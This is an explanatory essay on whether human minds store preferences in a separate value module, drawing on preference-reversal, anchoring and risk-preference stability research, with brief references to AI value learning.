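# Does the human mind hold its values in a separate part? What the science of preferences shows

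## What would it mean for a mind to contain a separate model of its values?

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, such as tea over coffee or a shorter commute over a larger flat. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what produces preferences. In one view, a person has something like a list of what matters to them and how much. They consult it when they face a choice, and the rest of the mind works out how to get the best option available. In the rival view, perception, memory, attention and rules of thumb produce an answer when a choice or question arises, without any such list. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

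A value module would be a part of the mind that holds what a person wants, separate from beliefs, perception and planning. In principle, someone could read it out and reuse it. It is hard to tell from behavior whether people have one, because a mind without one can behave in exactly the same way for a long time.

### Basic terms

Suppose an office worker, Ana, has an hour for lunch. She can turn left out of the door to a canteen that serves hot meals, or right to a park where she can sit in the sun. Most days she is hungry at noon and turns left.

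On those days, Ana prefers a meal to a rest. The subjective value of an option is a single quantity that measures how good it is for her at the time. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) lists the size of the reward, the chance of getting it, the delay and the effort as the factors that go into it. Personal values are broad, lasting aims such as security, fairness or achievement. Ana may care about her health all her life, and that may tilt her towards the soup, but health is not one of the options she is choosing between, and its importance to her does not fall once she has eaten.

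A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, say 10 for a meal and 4 for a rest. It may be only an observer's summary. If Ana's choices are consistent enough, an economist can find numbers that fit them without assuming that any numbers exist in her head. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes this formal use from a mechanistic one, in which the mind itself represents how good the options are and this representation causes the choice. Only the mechanistic claim bears on whether the mind has a value module. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, similarly objects that preferences as economists define them can predict decisions but don't help find the reasons for them.

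The next two terms come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error. A reward signal tracks good and bad outcomes inside the agent, and the agent learns from it. In the textbook version, described in lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019), the signal is one number per time step, and the agent's only goal is to maximize the total over the long run. For Ana, the signal might be whatever her brain produces when she takes her first mouthfuls. Reward differs from value. Standing in the canteen queue brings no reward itself, but it has a high value because it reliably leads to reward.

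A policy is a rule linking situations directly to actions or to probabilities of actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* writes it as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Ana's policy might be to turn left at noon 95 times in 100. A policy is enough to determine what an agent does, so behaviour alone does not prove that the agent has anything more than a policy.

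A world model is an agent's stored knowledge of how things are and what leads to what. For example, Ana knows that the canteen is on the left and that it runs out of food about one day in five. Some papers define it more broadly. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, give a world model three components: how actions lead from one situation to another, what outcomes lie where, and how desirable each outcome is. Kool et al. (2018) also include reward. This section leaves desirability out of the world model because the dispute is about whether it is separate from the rest of what a person knows. The planner is whatever turns wants and beliefs into actions, including any errors and biases in that process.

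### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strict sense in 1983. He listed nine features, among them speed, automatic operation, a specialised subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down. A system did not need all nine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes encapsulation as close to essential. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them.

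Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense, but belief formation and practical reasoning were not. He argued mainly from belief. Anything a person knows might bear on what else they should believe, and a sealed system could not draw on all of it. The argument also applies to choosing lunch. A rumour of a stomach bug, a bus strike or a sister's birthday can each change where Ana should go at noon, so a sealed system for choosing lunch would serve her badly.

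This counts strongly against a Fodorian module for choosing, but less against a store of wants that the choosing process uses. News of the stomach bug could change only what Ana expects to find on the left, without changing how much she likes a safe hot meal. Whether news works like that in real people is an empirical question that Fodor's argument doesn't settle.

Other theorists define modules more loosely. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define a module as a mechanism specialised for a particular job. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also requires that damage can impair the module selectively and that the rest of the mind cannot access its inner workings. A value module in this looser sense could take in information from anywhere. Such a module is conceivable, but the looser definition gives little reason to think it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy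 entry reviews the general arguments that the whole mind consists of modules and finds none compelling. It also reports little evidence from brain-damaged patients for modules in higher thought.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a way to treat separateness as a matter of degree, whereas both definitions make it sound all or nothing. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room even out after several hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

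Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. A value module in Ana's mind could therefore still change with experience. Years of reading about nutrition may change what she wants, but if her mind is nearly decomposable, her wants will not shift with every passing belief about the queue while she stands in it.

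A part also doesn't have to be in one place. In most physical systems, the pieces that interact strongly lie close together, so we can see the parts. But Simon observed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions at great distances. To find the parts of such a system, we have to look at what interacts with what. Brain imaging also shows that one region can serve several functions. A patch of cortex that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds, and most regions of any size take part in several kinds of task. A value module could therefore be spread over several regions that also do other things. Conversely, a single spot whose activity follows subjective value might only be receiving the result of a computation that happens all over the brain.

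### Two agents at noon

It helps to build a mind with a value module and a mind without one, and to send both out to lunch.

The planning agent has three parts. Its value table gives a meal 10 and a rest 4 when it is hungry, and gives 0 to coming away with nothing. Its world model gives turning left a 0.8 chance of a meal and turning right a 0.9 chance of a rest, since it sometimes rains. Its planner works out the expected utility of each action:

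EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number in the value table. The sum runs over all the outcomes. For the hungry agent:

EU(left) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

EU(right) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

Suppose two agents turn left at noon each day to get lunch. One chooses to turn left by evaluating where it will lead, while the other has only the rule "at noon, turn left". A colleague who watched both for a month of ordinary lunchtimes would see no difference between them. Psychologists have long thought of habits as working like the second agent's rule, and *Habits without values* turns this idea into a computational model, in which a stimulus triggers an action without any evaluation of what will follow.

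One day, a late breakfast leaves both agents full, so a meal is worth only 2 to them. On another day, they are hungry, but there is a notice that the canteen is shut.

| Situation | EU(left) | EU(right) | Planning agent | Rule agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, canteen open | 8 | 3.6 | left | left |
| Full, canteen open | 1.6 | 3.6 | right | left |
| Hungry, canteen shut | 0 | 3.6 | right | left |

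The planning agent adapts at once because a single number has changed in one of its parts and the planner recalculates, while the rule agent still walks to the canteen.

Real animals do both. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the standard experiment in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Researchers train rats to press a lever for food, then put them off the food, for instance by injecting them with lithium chloride after a meal to make them feel ill. They then return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can act only on what they already know. Rats with moderate training press much less, while those with extensive training keep pressing for food they no longer want.

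A single animal can do both within a few seconds. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs a planning system and a habit system side by side and follows whichever has the more certain estimate. People show the same mixture. Someone who has just moved house can plan the new route home, yet still drive to the old address when deep in conversation.

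An intermediate design is easy to mistake for a value module. Suppose an agent stores one number for each action, learned from experience: 8 for left and 3.6 for right. It holds values in some sense, but the 8 combines how good a meal is with how often the canteen has one, and, as Drummond and Niv point out, the agent has not stored those two things separately. If one of them changes, the agent cannot adjust it alone. It has to go left, get less than it expected, and revise the combined number. If each such trip moves the number a fifth of the way towards the new average of 1.6, the agent needs six trips before left falls below right. So storing a number for how good each action is does not amount to having a separate store of wants.

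The hunger test also has a limit, because it separates the two designs only when the agent is in a bodily state it did not experience in training. Niv, Joel and Dayan argue in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits can direct action properly in states that were present during training. A rule agent that had often gone out to lunch full would have learned a second rule, "at noon, if full, turn right", and would pass the test.

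An agent can adapt at once to a new state without planning. *Reward bases* describes a simple circuit that learns values in several dimensions and adjusts instantly when the body's needs change. An agent for Ana's lunch built this way would store how much food and how much rest each direction usually brings, and weight the two by current need. It would turn right when full, but when hungry it would still walk to the shut canteen, because it has no world model in which to record the notice. Its weights are a kind of small value module, so a separate store of wants can exist without a full planner.

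### Five tests

The comparison suggests what to look for in people.

1. Separateness. The component should be distinct from beliefs and planning. In the planning agent, the notice on the canteen door changes a probability and leaves the 10 alone, while breakfast changes the 10 and leaves the probabilities alone. If every change in what people believe also changed how much they wanted the outcomes themselves, there would be no such boundary to find.

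2. A common format. The value table puts food and rest on one scale, a common currency. A ranking would not do the same work. Knowing only that a meal beats a rest, the agent could not choose between a 0.3 chance of a meal and a 0.9 chance of a rest: with a meal at 10 the rest wins, by 3.6 to 3, and with a meal at 13 the meal wins, by 3.9 to 3.6. Sripada accordingly requires a common currency to carry magnitudes. Whether people need one is a live dispute, and a mind with separate tables for food and for rest would fail this test while still keeping its wants apart from its beliefs.

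3. Consistency. If the answer comes from a table, it should be the same however someone puts the question. Asked which it would take, which it would give up, or which it would pay more for, the hungry planning agent should favour the meal each time. Failure here is suggestive without being conclusive, because a sloppy planner can misread a perfectly good table. Success is not proof either, since a set of rules can happen to agree.

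4. Selective damage. Wipe the value table and the planning agent still knows where the canteen is and could find its way there on request, but it has no reason to go. Wipe the world model and it still ranks a meal above a rest, but cannot get either. The human parallel would be something like face blindness, in which a person loses the ability to recognise faces and keeps the rest of their sight. Rats show how carefully one has to read such evidence. Damage to one brain area, the prelimbic cortex, makes moderately trained rats go on pressing for spoiled food. That shows that planning and habit can come apart. It does not show that values come apart from knowledge inside the planning system, because a rat that had lost its map and a rat that had lost its wants would both go on pressing.

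5. Transfer. The component should be able to guide a different decision-maker. Copy the value table into an agent in another city, with another map, and that agent will look for hot meals there. Copy "at noon, turn left" and it will end up wherever left happens to lead.

Some AI researchers are interested in the transfer test. Sotala argues that a hypothetical AI system that learned human values and acted on them would need more than a record of past preferences. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, someone who knew only that rule could not have said whether to keep it. They would also have needed to know what landowners cared about, to see that high-flying aircraft did little to harm it. To pass the transfer test, a component has to hold what matters to a person in a form that still applies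 in new circumstances.

### Driving choice and describing oneself

The five tests apply to only one of the two meanings of "a model of one's values." The phrase can mean a component that drives choice, like the planning agent's value table, or a description the mind keeps of itself, such as what Ana would say if a friend asked what she cares about.

An agent's description of its values can be separate from what guides its choices. If the rule agent had a note reading "I value hot meals more than rest", it could use the note to fill in a questionnaire, and its answers would match its behaviour on most days. But it would still turn left at noon without the note. The planning agent may have no such note. If its value table is a module in Carruthers's sense, with its inner workings closed to the rest of the mind, the agent could choose well for years but explain its choices poorly.

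People's descriptions of their values can also conflict with what they do. Sotala mentions the drug addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it. On the self-description reading, the wish to be free of the craving might be the better guide to the addict's values, while on the driving reading, the craving belongs in the table too, with whatever weight it has when the addict chooses. Evidence that people can say what they care about, fluently and consistently over the years, bears directly only on the description. Applying it to the driving component as well would require showing that changing the description alone changes what people choose.

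## Do people's choices look as if they were read from stored preferences?

If people look up their preferences, they should put the options in the same order whenever the methods of asking are equivalent in theory. Economists call this requirement procedure invariance. Researchers can easily test it by asking the same people about the same options in two ways, close enough together in time that their needs and knowledge stay the same, and comparing the orders.

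### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets that they expected to fail this test. One pair looked like this:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

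The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94, so there is almost no reason to favour either based on average payout. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs like this one, picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play, and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

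The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but they asked more for the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher was rare, and 144 students never did it. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern. On a scale from 1 to 4, students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of that preference at 3.10 on average when they went on to contradict it, and at 3.06 when they did not.

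Two more experiments changed the conditions. One asked for the highest price people would pay for a bet, and the other used real money.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% of safe choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

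The real-money experiment had only 14 participants, but Lichtenstein and Slovic tested them carefully. Each student saw every pair of bets three times. Before the last choice, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of his first two answers and invited him to change his mind. The selling task used a rule devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak that rewards honest pricing. The student names a price, then a roulette wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the amount offered; if not, he plays it. His price affects only whether he sells, not how much he gets, so he does best to name exactly what the bet is worth to him. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

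The experimenter then tried to talk those 11 out of their inconsistency. If explaining it failed, he described a money pump. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $8, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The student now has neither bet and is $4 poorer, and the trades can be repeated. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. Such insistence is weak evidence of a stored preference, since people sometimes defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

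In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with casino patrons in Las Vegas instead of students and found reversals again, including for bets that lose money on average.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect, which they suspected came from something irrelevant to economics, such as imaginary stakes, indifference between the bets or confusion about selling. They paid some participants according to their answers, let people say they did not care which bet they played, and varied how they asked for a price. Reversals persisted despite these changes (Collins and James, 2015). By Grether and Plott's measure, paying people even made reversals more common.

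### Why the two questions get different answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the direction of the reversals because they thought people use the parts of a bet differently in the two tasks. Since the price and the prize are both amounts of money, someone naming a price starts from the prize and works downwards to allow for the chance of losing, but tends not to go far enough.

Suppose a student pricing the pair above makes only two thirds of the correction needed to account for the odds. For the safe bet, he starts at $4, needs to come down by 5 cents, and stops at about $3.97. For the long shot, he starts at $16, needs to come down by $12.06, and stops at $7.96. Correcting too little barely affects the safe bet's price but doubles the long shot's. The real prices showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, students on average asked 7 cents less than the expected value of the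 safe bets and $3.56 more than that of the long shots.

A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. People can compare the bets' chances and losses directly, and a 99% chance looks very good beside a 33% chance. One student said he picked the bet more likely to win him some points, but judged the long shot differently when he saw it alone because he was no longer comparing it with anything. Another admitted that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the size of the prize when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem."

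The buying-price experiment adds evidence for this account beyond the interviews. It used 49 pairs of bets with different possible wins and losses. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

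Buying prices also produced fewer reversals than selling prices, which is hard for standard theory to explain. Someone who pays $3 for a bet and wins $4 is only $1 ahead. Because paying changes the outcomes in this way, a person with a perfectly consistent utility function might choose one bet but offer more for the other. This reasoning doesn't apply to selling prices, yet they produced more reversals. The starting-point explanation fits better, because buyers are wary of overpaying and so move their price further from the prize.

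Reversals with gambles are weaker evidence against a value module than they first seem. The planning agent at lunchtime had stored values for a meal and a rest, but had to calculate the value of "an 80% chance of a meal" each time. Similarly, nobody has a stored value for a bet they have just seen. Even a person with a perfect table of values for sums of money would have to work out what the bet was worth, and might do so differently when setting a price than when making a choice. The reversals show that this calculation depends on the task. To find out whether the outcomes themselves have stored values, researchers need to ask about outcomes that people already know.

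### Prices from a social security number

In the 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six ordinary products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student first turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. A student whose number ended in 25, for example, had to say whether they would buy the wine at $25. Each student then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random draw could make either answer binding.

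Students with high social security numbers offered far more for wine than students with low ones, although the digits carry no information about wine. A person who looks up a stored value for a bottle should ignore them. The table gives average offers by where the student's number fell in the class.

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
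| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $12.45 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call this influence of an earlier number "anchoring." It greatly changed the amounts students gave but hardly affected how they ranked the items. More than 95% put the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness" because the starting level is arbitrary but later answers are consistent with it.

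They suggest that people come to such a question with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine, and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so she could say either yes or no to paying it for the average wine. Once she says yes, she has a precedent. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her, and the prices she names later will be consistent with that. An observer who saw only her later answers would find them orderly and might suppose that she had known her prices all along.

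Shoppers' uncertainty about how much they will enjoy a bottle of wine could explain such results, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an unpleasant noise, a high-pitched scream that people could hear in full before they priced it. They asked 132 people, mostly MIT students, how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents, others one of 50 cents, and others no figure. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in much the same proportions, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening.

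Random anchors affected how much people asked to be paid to hear noises, too. In a version with sounds ten times as long, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price. Those with numbers above the median then demanded $5.76 on average, and those below it $3.55. The order of the sounds also mattered. For the same 300-second sound, students who had just priced a shorter one asked for $5.56, and students who had just priced a longer one asked for $3.65. In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave people three anchors one after another, each with a different noise. When people priced the third noise, the first anchor still had more effect than the latest, which fits the idea that an early answer becomes a precedent.

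### How well the anchoring results have held up

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the shopping result. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported laboratory studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (willingness to pay and willingness to accept). Their students drew a random number on a computer and then priced goods such as a keyboard, a calculator and chocolates. In the selling version, with 79 usable participants, only one of the six products showed a statistically significant correlation between number and price, a weak one of 0.21. Ariely and colleagues, with fewer participants, had found correlations between 0.32 and 0.52 for all six of their products.

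The buying version, which is closer to the original, showed no anchoring. Students with the lowest numbers offered an average of $30.70 for the keyboard, and those with the highest offered $28.31. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no anchoring when they tried the same procedure on simple lotteries. Unlike the original, their studies ran in a laboratory instead of a classroom, used some different products, and explained the pricing rule as part of the session. Any of these changes might account for the different results, but, as they point out, an effect that such changes can remove is not very robust.

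Pooled results lie between the two. Maniadis and co-authors, in *Anchoring in economics*, combined 53 studies of anchoring on buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early reports. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random and in studies outside the laboratory. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a much bigger analysis, covers 2,603 measured effects on numerical judgments of every kind. It puts the typical gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large. Its published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. Maniadis and co-authors, by contrast, found that payment made no clear difference.

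An anchor shows that a price was arbitrary only if it plainly carries no information, as with a random number, and the evidence for an effect is weakest for these anchors. If a shop assistant suggests $60 for a keyboard, a shopper may reasonably take it as a hint about quality or the going rate, and a person with settled preferences would respond to it too. The first experiment's threefold differences are therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary people's prices usually are. Prices are still somewhat arbitrary, especially for things with no familiar market price, such as an annoying sound.

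### What the constructed-preference thesis claims

Paul Slovic and the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson concluded from findings like these that people often construct a preference when they have to answer, rather than just reporting one they already had. Payne, Bettman and Johnson stress that calculating an overall value is hard work. People know several ways to decide, from adding up every advantage to comparing options on the one feature that matters most, and they switch between them according to the effort involved and the accuracy they need. People use different methods for different tasks, and the method can affect which option they choose. Supporters of the thesis also cite cases in which adding an option changes which of the original ones people choose.

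Two claims go under this name, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that the question partly shapes the answer. A stored subjective value may lie behind the response, but the way someone asks affects how the person uses that value, and no method of asking measures it without also influencing the answer. Preference reversals and anchoring are enough to establish the weaker claim, at least for unfamiliar options.

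The strong claim is that people have no stored preferences to look up. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv read Lichtenstein and Slovic as saying that people work out a choice largely ad hoc from the options in front of them, without placing those options on a common scale of value. Hayden and Niv themselves accept that the brain can calculate such values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. Someone can see at once that a car is better than an orange without assigning a value to either, and when two options are close, a rule of thumb or a random pick may be enough. Hayden and Niv point to several models of choice without values, including query theory.

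Ariely and colleagues concluded that their students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" personal values for ordinary products. This leaves open both the strong claim, that the students had no such values, and the weaker one, that they had values they couldn't retrieve. The weaker claim is compatible with a value module that the rest of the mind reads badly.

A third possibility, between these two, is that people might construct preferences from lasting materials, such as tastes, memories of earlier choices and personal values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view, arguing that people build preferences from reasons and values, and that an AI system that learned only the preferences would miss those reasons and values. A mind like this stores the materials but no finished ranking of the options. Whether it has a value module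 depends on whether the materials have fixed weights. If fairness matters a lot to someone in one conversation and very little in the next, a stored value of "fairness" does not determine what that person wants.

Consistency alone cannot decide between the strong claim and its rivals. Separate rules can happen to agree and so produce consistent choices, while a planner can choose inconsistently because it misreads a good table of stored values. The main replies to the strong claim include more specific predictions.

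### Could a stored value be read badly?

One reply keeps the value table and puts the fault in the reading. The simplest version adds random error. A standard formula for this, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β sets how reliable the reading is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows he chooses the better option more often. If a student's true values are 5 for the safe bet and 4 for the long shot, and β = 1, he chooses the safe bet about 73% of the time. If the prices he puts on the bets are equally unreliable, he will choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher about 20% of the time, and make the opposite reversal equally often.

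Real reversals are far less balanced, as the 83% and 6% in the first experiment show. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a version that lets choosing and pricing have different error rates. Let p be the share of cases in which people truly prefer the safe bet. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price give a value for p × (1 − p). That product is at most 0.25, when p is one half, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. No value of p fits these results, so random error in reading a single stored order cannot fully explain the reversals.

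Bias, by contrast, can produce systematic reversals from a stored order that never changes. Suppose the student's stored values are $4.50 for the safe bet and $3.90 for the long shot, and pricing a bet adds a quarter of its top prize. He chooses the safe bet, since 4.50 beats 3.90, but he prices it at $5.50 and the long shot at $7.90. He will reverse every time, always in the same direction. Some randomness in his choices would also produce an occasional reversal in the opposite direction. Collins and James conclude that the type of response and randomness in choice together explain preference reversals.

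The results of the 49-pair experiment are hard to explain by this kind of bias. If a price were the stored value of the whole bet plus a distortion, everything that affected the stored value would also affect the price. Losses strongly influenced people's choices but showed no effect on which bet they priced higher. To set a price, some students took a fixed amount off the prize, or multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the loss. They do not seem to have consulted an overall value for the bet. Someone who believes in stored values could still argue that people have settled values for the individual outcomes, such as $4 and $16, but combine them carelessly. The gambling data do not rule that out.

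The persuasion sessions might have helped show whether people had a stored order of preferences. If one answer came from a stored order and the other was a slip, most people who saw the conflict should have corrected the same answer, and so should others who went through the same exercise. If there was no stored order, the answer people changed should have depended on the experimenter's wording. Lichtenstein and Slovic report how many people changed their minds, but not whether they changed the choice or the price.

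### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

Charles Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, later defended stable preferences in another way. His discovered-preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but must find out what they are. On this view, their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and easily swayed. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they learn what they want, and the inconsistencies fade. If so, early experiments tested people before they had learned their preferences.

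Some evidence supports this. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied choices and prices under various combinations of payment, repetition, feedback and trading in markets, and Collins and James credit the study with reducing the number of reversals. This fits Plott's view, but it also has another explanation. Ariely and colleagues note that people who bid for gambles in such auctions adjusted their bids to the market price, which reflects what others have bid. Someone who copies the going price will look more consistent without having discovered anything about his own preferences.

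Ariely and colleagues used an auction to test the two explanations. They put 53 students into groups of six to eight and had them bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the scream. The three lowest bidders in each round heard it and received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Both kinds of group should move towards the same price if practice uncovers a preference people already had, but each group should settle on its own price if people copy one another.

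Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups showed no sign of moving toward each other. For a 60-second noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the low-anchor group and $2.11 in the high-anchor group. The winners' payments averaged 8 cents a sound after the low anchor and 59 cents after the high one.

This is a problem for the discovered-preference hypothesis, though a limited one. Nine rounds in under half an hour are little practice compared with years of buying coffee, and people don't normally need to put a dollar price on hearing a scream. The hypothesis does better with everyday goods, which people have had time to learn to value. It would predict that random anchors fail to move keyboard prices, as happened in Los Angeles. Together, the two sets of results suggest that experience gives people stable prices for some things, and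 that in a new domain they may settle on the wrong price and keep it.

### Tastes that exist before anyone asks

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, accepts that context affects answers but thinks the research has exaggerated how much people invent. In a 2008 article he argued that people have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike certain things. These can lie dormant. A person may be disposed to enjoy a fruit she has never tasted or a device nobody has built yet, and will like it when she tries it, whatever a researcher said beforehand. Experiments on how people construct preferences tend to use options that are nearly matched, as the two bets were, so small influences decide the outcome. If the options were as different as soup and vinegar, most people would choose the soup however the question was framed.

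One result from the noise experiments supports him. After the students whose anchors came from their social security numbers had priced their sounds, they ranked 300 seconds of the scream among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds, having a blood test or finding that a carton of milk had gone off. The anchor had changed their prices by more than half, but it had no detectable effect on the noise's rank, which on average fell between the missed bus and the spoiled milk. So the students could judge fairly firmly how unpleasant the noise was compared with other things, but had only a very loose idea of what that came to in dollars.

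By contrast, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in the three studies of *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. People therefore can't have an inherent preference about every experience. The case for inherent preferences looks strongest for strong sensations and weakest for mixed experiences that a person could see as either a treat or a chore.

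Even where Simonson is right, his point supports a value module less than it appears to. A disposition to enjoy a new fruit may lie in how the tongue and gut respond to sugar rather than in a stored list of wants. The person may work out a liking from that response on the spot, in the same way each time. His argument does show that constructed preferences need not be arbitrary, since a process that starts from the same body and senses can keep producing the same ranking.

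The stable orders in these experiments could also come from memory. A shopper who remembers saying yes to the average wine at $25 and wants to be consistent will rank the rare wine higher, whether or not she had any view of it before. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered every past choice and tried to stay consistent with it would never contradict herself, even if her first choice was random. Their noise sessions lasted only about 25 minutes, and Lichtenstein and Slovic left only an hour between choosing and pricing. To tell a stored preference from a remembered answer, researchers have to retest people after they have had time to forget their answers.

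## Which preferences and personal values stay the same over the years?

Most people forget their exact answers to a questionnaire within six months. If they give similar answers when they take it again, they are probably not just repeating themselves, so something else about them must have lasted. Studies that repeat a questionnaire in this way are the strongest behavioural evidence that the mind stores something like wants. Most of them measure how willing people are to take risks or which broad aims matter most to them.

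### Two kinds of agreement

To measure stability, researchers test the same people twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A test-retest correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. Convergent validity is the agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing. For example, people who call themselves risk-takers should also pick riskier bets. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives common benchmarks of 0.8 for a retest after a week or two and at least 0.5 for agreement between measures.

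A test-retest correlation can be high even when everyone has changed. If everyone in a group becomes one point more cautious, the correlation is still 1. So researchers also look at average scores and at how each person ranks their own aims.

### Willingness to take risks

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests with 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about attitudes, and others were reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were choice tasks, such as picking between lotteries, mostly for real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants took the tests again.

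In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. Their model separates random error from real change. In this model, reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Retest after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Agreement with measures of the same kind (Frey; Bagaïni) |
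|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about attitudes | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.20; 0.41 |
| Reports of risky activities | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.18; 0.21 |
| Choice tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.08; 0.20 |

In the larger analysis, random error accounts for about three quarters of the differences between people on a typical choice task. The figures for reported risky activities range from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Smoking is a poor guide to stored preferences, though, because addiction can keep people smoking whatever they think of the risk.

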